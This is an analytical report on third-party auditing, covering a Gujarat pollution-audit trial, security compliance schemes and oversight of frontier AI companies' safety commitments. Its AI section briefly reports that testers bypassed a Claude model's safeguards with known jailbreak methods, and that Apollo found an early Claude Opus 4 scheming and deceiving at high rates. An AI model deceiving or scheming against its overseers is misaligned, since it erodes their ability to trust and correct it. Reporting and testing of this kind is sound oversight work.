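- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

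Checking one reading in five is enough to make regular cheating risky. An auditor who invented the readings for ten plant visits would have only about an 11% chance of avoiding every back-check.

The researchers also needed true readings from plants in the old system. Near the end of the second year, the back-checkers visited a sample of plants in both groups, without warning the old system's auditors beforehand. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants, including plants that hadn't filed an audit report. This mattered because roughly three in ten plants filed none in a given year, and the worst polluters had the most reason not to file.

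### How bunching exposed the false readings

Suppose the legal limit is 150 and ten plants have true readings of 60, 80, 120, 140, 170, 200, 230, 270, 320 and 380. An honest auditor reports six plants over the limit and two just under it. A dishonest auditor replaces the six illegal readings with numbers like 135 and 145, so eight of the ten plants appear just under the limit and none over it. A regulator who doesn't know the true readings can still see that this pattern is odd.

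The real reports looked much like this. The table shows particle readings from boiler smoke at 74 plants under the old system, where the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25% below the limit | 20% | 22% |
| Up to 25% below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Bunching alone doesn't prove fraud, but the back-checks showed no bunching. They would have if plants were spending just enough on cleaning to get under the limit, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet.

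Auditors who hadn't taken a measurement probably wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention. Part of the gap between their readings and the back-checkers' may exist because auditors came by appointment and back-checkers didn't, so a plant could have switched on its cleaning equipment for the audit and gotten an accurate low reading. But plants in the new system also knew when their auditor was coming, and the gap there was much smaller. It would also be hard for so many plants to land in the same narrow range by running their equipment for a day.

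### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old system, 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the legal limit. The auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher, so about 29 of every 100 readings were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

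Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers assigned and paid it than when the plant did. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest firms. This is a problem for schemes that rely mainly on accreditation, because a certified firm that reports accurately for one client may not do so for the next.

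Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. But plants that released their waste water without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A plant could therefore cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the limit, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

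Nearly all of the measured drop in pollution was in water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, says plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%. That somewhat overstates the result, because the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated fall in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants also had bad records and high levels of other pollutants. That is reasonable, but the evidence that reports became more honest is clearly stronger than the evidence that plants became cleaner.

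The plants that cut their pollution most were those that risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants. It threatened closure or disconnected the plant in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when readings were more than ten times the limit.

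### Which change did the work?

The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would still have a reason to skip them.

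The evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, is weaker because it comes from comparisons that didn't use random assignment. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the bonus helped. But auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution from the start of the first year, before the bonus existed. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

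The old system also provides some evidence that rotation alone doesn't make audits reliable. It made plants change audit firms after three years, and the reports were still unreliable. A plant that has to replace a lenient auditor can choose another lenient one.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. J-PAL doesn't mention back-checks or accuracy bonuses in its description of the statewide system. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave audit fees to later guidelines. If the trial's measures do depend on each other, both schemes may achieve less than the trial did.

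### Payment, rotation and training in other fields

Evidence from bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while investors went on paying its rival S&P until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P started charging issuers, then rose by about a fifth of a rating category to match them. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since an agency that works for the issuer may learn more about it.

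Punishing rating agencies after the fact doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Some loans become more expensive when the borrower's credit rating falls, so a downgrade costs the rating agency's client money. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in that cost made a downgrade in any quarter about 26% less likely. This link didn't weaken after S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over ratings inflated before the 2008 financial crisis and renewed their commitment to quality.

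Factory inspections are more like security assessments, because an inspector has to check many things in one visit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did them all, mostly for brands that bought from the factories. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

Auditors found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. They found 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams found about one more violation when their most highly trained member had taken nine of the company's courses rather than two. These courses taught specific skills, such as how to spot a falsified payroll. Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference and, more surprisingly, neither did arriving unannounced.

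The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, which controls for many differences between factories, but nobody assigned the payers or the auditors at random. It also had no back-checks, so a longer list of violations could come from a fussier auditor rather than a more accurate one.

The 8% difference is much smaller than the 80% fall in false passes in Gujarat, though the two figures measure different things, and factory auditors may have started out more honest. Still, a security scheme that changed only who pays the auditor would probably see a modest improvement.

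Rotation also has a drawback, because each new assessor has to learn how the client's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this takes a long time, as it does with a company's accounts. Learning a large computer network surely takes a long time too.

### How far it carries over to security

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* calls it "reasonable to assume" that adapted versions of the reforms would have similar results elsewhere. The conflict of interest is much the same in security, but security is harder to measure and bad results often have milder consequences.

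A back-checker in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's reading at the same chimney with the same kind of equipment. Security assessments are harder to repeat, because two competent assessors can honestly disagree about whether a control is adequate, and the company may have changed its systems between their visits. Paying assessors to agree with a back-check would then partly reward them for guessing a colleague's opinion. But a security scheme could start by back-checking controls that are about as easy to measure as smoke, such as whether former employees' accounts are closed and laptops have the latest update.

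It could also look for scores bunched just above the pass mark. Under CMMC, a contractor needed at least 88 of 110 points for a conditional pass. If far more contractors scored 88 or 89 than 86 or 87, that would be a reason to re-score some of them, though the pattern could also arise because contractors stopped improving once they reached 88.

Carbon offsets show how hard it is to judge auditors without random back-checks. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports on a study of 95 projects that had passed an audit despite overstating their climate benefits. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply from the projects' registry, points out that the researchers picked those 95 out of 2,485 because they already knew the credits were overstated. Verra is right that such a sample can't give an error rate. The list of companies that passed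 a PCI DSS assessment and then lost card data has the same weakness.

The other difference is that Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down after a bad report. A SOC 2 report goes to customers, who may not read it. Federal officials approved Microsoft's GCC High despite its known problems because agencies already depended on it. If nobody acts on bad reports, making assessors more honest will improve the information but do little for security.

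A security trial could copy most of Gujarat's design, but it would have trouble measuring the harm that audits are meant to reduce. In Gujarat that harm was pollution, which the researchers could measure at every plant they surveyed. A security trial with about 240 companies in each group could test whether assessors' reports became more accurate, and perhaps whether companies put more controls in place, but serious breaches are too rare for a trial of that size to detect a reduction.

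## Comparing the regimes: what improved and what did not

Outside assessment has made reports more accurate where somebody independent also checked the assessors. It has led some organisations to add controls, though they often don't keep all of them in place. Nobody has good evidence on whether outside assessment reduces breaches. The table compares the schemes, with the Gujarat pollution trial in the last row.

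| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What the assessor examines | Who checks the assessor | What follows from failing | How often | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, largest merchants | Merchant | Documents, interviews, samples of systems | Card industry council | Breach of the card account's terms; possible fines after a theft | Yearly, plus quarterly scans | Interim compliance, known breaches, one test of scanners |
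| SOC 2, Type 2 | Supplier | Documents and samples from a past period | Another accounting firm, every three years | Qualified report, perhaps a lost sale | When customers ask | Almost none |
| FedRAMP, traditional process | Cloud provider | Documents and tests of controls | FedRAMP staff, from documents | No authorisation | Key controls yearly | Agencies' opinions |
| Defense Department checks (DIBCAC) | Government | Security plan, sometimes live systems | Inspector general, rarely | Lower score, possible fraud case | Selected contractors | Self-scores against re-scores |
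| CMMC Level 2 (suspended) | Contractor | Documents, interviews, tests | Cyber AB and DIBCAC | No contract | Every three years | Pass rate |
| Swift | Bank, often using its own auditors | Evidence for Swift's controls | Swift, since 2023 | Other banks may refuse business | Yearly | Reported compliance, fraud cases |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | Company | Sample of live devices | IASME | No Plus certificate | Yearly | Insurance claims, mostly for the basic level |
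| Gujarat trial | Researchers, from a common pool | Pollution readings | Back-checkers, one reading in five | Possible closure by the regulator | Yearly | Back-checks and a pollution survey |

In six of the eight rows, the assessed organisation picks its own assessor. The other two, Gujarat and DIBCAC, are the only ones with published comparisons between what real organisations or their auditors reported and what an independent second check found.

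### Accuracy of reports

Self-reports can be badly wrong, as DIBCAC found when it re-scored 16 contractors in 2022. Hired assessors can be wrong too. Gujarat's plants hired certified auditors who often reported false passes, and all six commercial scanners certified the deliberately flawed online shop. A scheme that replaces self-attestation with an assessor chosen by the client may therefore still produce unreliable reports.

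The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that this can be fixed, though it tested pollution audits. None of the schemes that use QSAs, 3PAOs or C3PAOs seems to have published a re-assessment of a random sample, so it is unknown how often these assessors wrongly pass a client.

### Controls in place

In several cases, organisations changed their systems because of an assessment. Cloud providers rebuilt parts of their services for FedRAMP, two defence contractors fixed their login systems during an audit, and Marl corrected faults that its Cyber Essentials Plus assessor found. These are real gains, but nobody counted the organisations that made no changes.

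The *2026 Trust Report* (2026) from HITRUST, a US body that certifies companies' data security, shows that returning customers needed fewer fixes than customers overall. On HITRUST's mid-level certificate, returning customers averaged 2.6 required fixes per assessment, compared with 5.2 for all customers. On its most demanding certificate, the averages were closer, at 6.4 and 7.2. Some of the difference is probably due to improved security, but customers that struggled may not have come back, and those that did had learned what assessors look for.

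Smaller organisations may gain most from outside assessment. A 2023 study examined Norwegian electricity grid operators' use of ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security that outside bodies certify. According to a summary on researcher Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard's university page at NTNU, certification had a significant positive effect on technical security at small operators. The result was inconclusive for medium-sized operators and pointed to a negative effect at large ones.

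A study of 243 US hospitals found something similar. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) found that compliance had no effect on actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. These hospitals probably already had most of the required controls. This fits the argument that a first SOC 2 audit improves security more at a ten-person startup than at a bank.

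Keeping controls in place is another matter, as Verizon's interim checks of card companies showed.

### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

HITRUST reports the most flattering figures. It says that 99.62% of the environments it certified had no reported breach in 2025, and contrasts this with surveys in which at least 40% of companies had suffered a breach.

The surveys are a poor comparison for HITRUST's figures because HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified environment, which may be one product or one data centre, while the surveys cover whole companies. One survey, of British businesses, counts any "breach or attack", including attacks that failed. HITRUST requires customers by contract to report breaches, has assessors ask about them at the one-year check on its most demanding certificate, and searches public sources. But all three methods will miss a breach that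 the customer never noticed.

*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) provides a better benchmark because it matched publicly reported breaches to companies listed on US stock exchanges. A listed company had a publicly reported breach in about 1.2% of years. HITRUST's rate for 2025 was 0.38%, roughly a third of that, but its narrower scope could easily account for the difference.

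Both figures are surely too low. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the number reported.

HITRUST also checked the 50 largest healthcare breaches reported to the US government in 2025 and found that none occurred in an environment it had certified. This is weaker evidence for certification than it seems, because the result depends on how much of the industry is certified. If certified environments made up 1% of the places where such breaches could happen, and certification had no effect, there would still be about a 61% chance that none of the 50 occurred in one.

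South Korea's figures look much worse. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that 27 of the 263 companies with the country's ISMS-P data-protection certificate, about 10%, had suffered breaches by December 2025. They included the online retailer Coupang, which lost the data of 33.7 million customers. This count covers several years and has no comparison group, so it is no better than HITRUST's as evidence of whether certification works.

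Liu's main results are more useful because they come from changes that the companies didn't choose. Auditors of listed companies' accounts also test some computer controls, such as limits on who can alter financial records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator, first inspected different audit firms in different years, so Liu compared the clients of firms it had already inspected with the clients of firms it hadn't yet inspected. After their auditor's first inspection, clients were about 20% less likely to have a breach.

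The estimate is shaky because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, comes mainly from small audit firms, and shows the decline starting a year before the inspection. Liu suggests that companies were tightening their controls in anticipation, but the decline may have had another cause. The University of Chicago's business school, its Stigler Center and the Deloitte Foundation funded the work, and Deloitte's audit business would benefit from the conclusion. Even so, the study comes closest to showing that checking the assessors reduces breaches.

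Liu also found that after one of an audit firm's clients suffered a breach, the firm's clients in other states became about 40% less likely to suffer one, though the effect took at least two years to appear. Heartland's chief executive had complained that card assessors didn't pass on lessons from breaches. If Liu is right, some auditors do, and a scheme that helped assessors share news of attacks could produce the benefit much faster.

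One study found a benefit from hospitals' own attestations. US hospitals could declare that they had reached the first stage of "meaningful use" of electronic health records, a federal standard that also covered the protection of patient data. Kwon and Johnson, in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared changes in breaches at hospitals that did so with changes at similar hospitals that didn't. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell, and attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders. Hospitals may have prepared hard for the declaration and then relaxed, as card companies seem to do between assessments.

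Share prices are even less useful for comparing the regimes. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) studied how markets reacted when companies earned ISO 27001 or Cyber Essentials certificates, and found that the ISO certificates were associated with slightly lower returns than expected. Investors may have disliked the cost, or guessed that a company seeking a certificate had a problem to fix.

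### Which controls predict incidents and claims

If assessment works by getting controls installed, its value depends on whether the controls stop attacks. This is hard to establish because companies buy security after an attack, so a simple comparison makes security look harmful.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues encountered this in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, where Israeli businesses with more controls reported more incidents. Their data came from a mandatory survey that the state statistics bureau conducted for the National Cyber Directorate.

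To get around the problem, the researchers used a 2017 government directive on security. Among the 993 firms that knew about it, they compared the 384 that said they had fully implemented it with the rest. The directive came out at least two years before the incidents in the survey, so firms that followed it had probably added its controls before those incidents. The firms that reported full implementation had an average of 15.8 of the 20 controls in the survey, compared with 14.7 for the others. In the past year, 42% of them had to deal with an incident, compared with 49% of the others.

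After adjusting for size, industry and other things that attract attackers, the researchers estimated the effect of six basic controls:

- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor login
- malware detection
- software that its maker still supports
- encryption

For the riskiest firms, having all six cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

That is a huge effect, and probably an overestimate. The method attributes a difference of about seven percentage points in incidents to a difference of about one control. A firm that follows a government directive of more than 140 pages is probably careful in ways that a list of 20 controls doesn't capture, and the estimate attributes the effect of all that care to the controls. "Incident" also includes attempted attacks that staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm. The size of the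 effect is not settled, but the direction is believable. The six controls also overlap heavily with the five in Cyber Essentials.

Insurance data support the same conclusion. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan matched its records of cyber claims with clients' answers to a long self-assessment questionnaire. It reported that companies using automated "hardening", which applies secure settings across all their systems, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. In a later report, the company found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious one.

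Marsh McLennan, which did the research, sells advice on cyber risk, and companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too. The difference between a factor of six and 13% is still informative about risk, and a standard that gave both controls the same weight would ignore it. An assessor with limited time should look at the settings first.

Both the Israeli and the insurance data consist of organisations' own answers, which no assessor had verified. Those answers still had some predictive value, so self-reports can evidently be informative when the question is specific and the respondent has no strong reason to lie. The Israeli firms had little to gain from lying, and most admitted that they hadn't fully implemented the directive. Marsh McLennan's clients had more reason to exaggerate, since insurers now refuse to cover companies that lack certain controls.

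### Why some checks worked better than others

Assessors' incentives explain a good deal about their accuracy. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly about plants that hadn't hired them, so lack of skill can't have been the main problem. But reviewers the client doesn't pay can still give way, as FedRAMP's staff did over GCC High, and a firm the client pays can be strict, as Kratos allegedly was with Danielle Hillmer.

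Weak standards explain less of the security failures than critics of compliance suggest. Heartland's web form, the defence contractors' missing login checks and the planted flaws in the online shop all broke written rules. The best counterexample is Microsoft, whose security plan didn't mention that it used engineers in China. Tougher standards don't prevent every failure either. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification for products such as smart cards, notes that researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels of assurance.

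Some of what the scanners missed is excusable because some controls are hard to measure. Gujarat's auditors, however, invented readings for smoke, which is easy to measure. A false report is easier to catch when the thing reported is easy to measure, but only if somebody repeats the measurement.

Penalties for false statements are the hardest explanation to test. Many defence contractors lowered their scores after DIBCAC announced its checks in March 2022, only five months after the Justice Department began using the False Claims Act against cybersecurity failures. The lower scores could reflect the expected checks, fear of penalties, or both, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

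The accuracy of an assessment seems to depend most on the assessor's incentives and the chance of a second check. Security itself seems to depend at least as much on what happens after a bad report. The Gujarat plants that cut their pollution most were those that faced closure, whereas Microsoft could keep selling GCC High throughout a review that was going badly.

### The case for documentation

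Paperwork can improve security, although critics treat the two as opposites. If a written policy names the person who must close departing employees' accounts, a manager knows whom to ask when an account stays open. Without such a policy, the personnel office and the IT department can each assume that the other is closing the accounts.

Documents also make failures measurable. The inspector general's auditors could show that defence contractors were late in fixing known flaws because the contractors had put their own deadlines in writing. A missing document can also be revealing, as FedRAMP's reviewers found when Microsoft struggled to diagram its data flows. The copied sentences in Delve's reports could be detected only because the reports were in writing.

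The legal value may be even greater, as MORSECORP learned from its posted score. But the document has this value only if it makes a claim that someone can prove false, such as "110 out of 110" or "we close accounts within one working day", rather than a general statement like "we take a risk-based approach to access".

The danger is that an organisation adopts the documents and stops there. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They concluded that security spending reduced breaches over time only at hospitals that built security into their daily work, not at "symbolic" adopters, which they compare to a house with an alarm sticker and no alarm.

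The researchers never observed which hospitals' adoption was symbolic. Their model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over time, and they labelled the groups using traits, such as size and ownership, that theory associates with symbolic adoption. Because breaches helped define the groups, the finding that one group had more trouble with breaches follows partly from the method. Small hospitals might also have done worse because they had less money, even if their adoption was sincere.

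In South Korea, a certificate based mainly on documents could weaken deterrence by reducing the penalty for bad security. A company that breaks the data-protection law can use its certificate to argue for a fine up to 50% lower, and by December 2025 the authorities had never revoked a certificate, even after a breach. SK Telecom did not get the reduction, but only because its certificate covered just a few customer services.

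The government changed course later that December, when it said it would revoke certificates for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) describes a broader reform announced in April 2026. Assessors will have to visit companies, watch live demonstrations and try to break into the systems. Reviews of the certification bodies' own reliability will affect how much work they get. Most of this takes effect in 2027. Companies will still write their own policies, but assessors will compare them with the systems before a certificate can earn a discount.

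## Who checks frontier AI companies' safety commitments now

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced AI models, write their own safety rules, run most of the tests and publish the results. Outsiders test some models, usually with the company's agreement. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until a month after that to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is meant to check.

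### Promises without a penalty

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised to have staff and outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, which the industry calls red-teaming. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new public model and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The companies reported on their own progress, and the White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments.

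At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that would define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own level, and it didn't have to involve outsiders in the process as long as it disclosed this.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed the deadline and faced no penalty. It published only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and finished it in August.

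### Rules the company can rewrite

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards before it releases any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. When companies release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the results. Google calls its version a model card.

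AI companies write their own safety frameworks. Each company usually also decides for itself whether its framework is good enough, whether it followed the framework, and whether a model has reached the level the framework defines as dangerous. Companies also write their own rules under SOC 2, but an accountant judges the result.

The company can also change the framework, whereas a defence contractor can't drop one of its 110 requirements because it finds it too costly. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good while its competitors carried on, which may be right. The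 same revision added regular risk reports, some with outside review.

### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score the 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%.

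The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. This promise is important because a developer can't regain control of a stolen model, but there is little evidence about whether companies are keeping it.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. An outside assessor would be most useful for this sort of control, because the assessor could inspect the defences and publish only the conclusion.

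The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, publishes a broader set of grades called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public documents and a company questionnaire, and eight experts graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers each got a D or D−.

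The weakest area was "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that are much more capable than people. No company got better than a D. These grades depend heavily on what the experts think a good plan would contain, and the institute that hosted the panel opposes building such systems, so it was unlikely to be lenient. But the companies' plans are public, so readers can check whether the panel was too harsh.

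Both scorecards measure openness better than they measure safety, so a company that fully described poor tests could outscore one that ran good tests without disclosing them.

### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Within days it offered the model free to users of its Gemini app. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available.

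Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. TechCrunch reported that outside experts found the card sparse and that it didn't mention Google's safety framework, so readers couldn't tell whether Google had followed the framework. Google published a fuller version at the end of the month. That August, Time reported that 60 British politicians had signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

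Google appears to have broken its 2023 commitment to reports for "all new significant model public releases", which almost certainly covered a flagship model that anyone could use for free. It had a better defence under the Seoul commitments, which asked for public transparency but set no deadline for each model.

Nobody had the job of deciding whether Google had broken its commitment. A payment card company can rule that a merchant has broken its standard, and a FedRAMP reviewer can refuse to proceed without a document. Google's critics could only write letters, although the letters and press coverage may have led Google to publish the fuller model card sooner. The case doesn't show whether Gemini was dangerous. Google may have done all the right tests in March and been slow to write them up, but its users couldn't have known.

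### Outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, are government bodies that test frontier models before or after release. Two independent research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, do similar work.

| Tester | Who grants access before release | What it mainly examines | Who publishes | Can it stop a release? |
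|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The company | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, strength of safeguards | AISI or the company | No |
| CAISI | The company, by voluntary agreement | Hacking, biological and chemical risks | CAISI or the company | No |
| METR | The company | How long a task a model can complete alone; companies' arguments that their models are safe | METR, sometimes with the company's approval, or the company | No |
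| Apollo Research | The company | Whether a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goals | Often the company, in its system card | No |

The tests do find problems. In November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes published a report on their pre-release tests of the model. The US testers used publicly known methods to get past its safeguards, and in most cases it then answered malicious requests. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

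Apollo gave a much blunter warning in 2025, after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it even inside the company. Anthropic said it had fixed a bug in that version, and it released a later one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, whereas FedRAMP's assessors allegedly voiced their worst doubts about Microsoft only in private. But the public learned of Apollo's warning because Anthropic chose to publish it.

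A tester may also need the company's approval to publish. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR learned more than an outsider normally would, including details that helped it interpret the results, and in return OpenAI got a say over the text.

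METR's review of an Anthropic risk report that October was closer to an audit because it assessed the company's case for safety, whereas most outside tests look at what a model can do. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work, broadly agreed with the conclusion, and published its disagreements with parts of the reasoning. It still depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence.

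In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the US government a more regular way to do its own testing. Companies can now give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking for up to 30 days. PPC Land reports that a draft had proposed 90 days and that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including his former AI adviser David Sacks. Fortune (2026) reports that he cancelled a signing event in May because he didn't want to put the US lead over China at risk. The review is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to approve or block a launch.

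A month is long enough to find many problems, but a company can release the model anyway if it disagrees with the findings, or decline to take part if it expects a bad result.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of the voluntary promises legally binding. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report and state how far outsiders took part in assessing the model. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

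SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the threshold. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so it relies on self-attestation with a modest penalty for lying.

It might not have settled the Gemini dispute either. The report is due by the time a company deploys a model, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A company could argue that an "experimental" release falls under that exception, though the argument would be weak for a free app with millions of users.

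New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar rules on publishing a framework but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

European officials have much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

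Under the code, a company sends its safety framework and a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company has searched and can't find anyone qualified. While qualified evaluators are so scarce, the second exception could apply so often that the requirement has little effect.

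Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market. None of the four testers in the table has comparable powers. A company that declines to sign the code is still subject to the Commission's scrutiny.

US federal law has no equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's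 milder FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Federal legislation looks unlikely for now. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes it. House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed an earlier House task force's proposals as obsolete and called consensus "elusive".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House got a voluntary agreement instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Later White House statements list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in xAI's place. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

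Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
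4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already organise their financial controls in much the same way. The fourth layer matters more than it may seem to, because someone inside the company often already knows about a problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A board committee that received those concerns directly might have acted on them, or it might have deferred to the executives.

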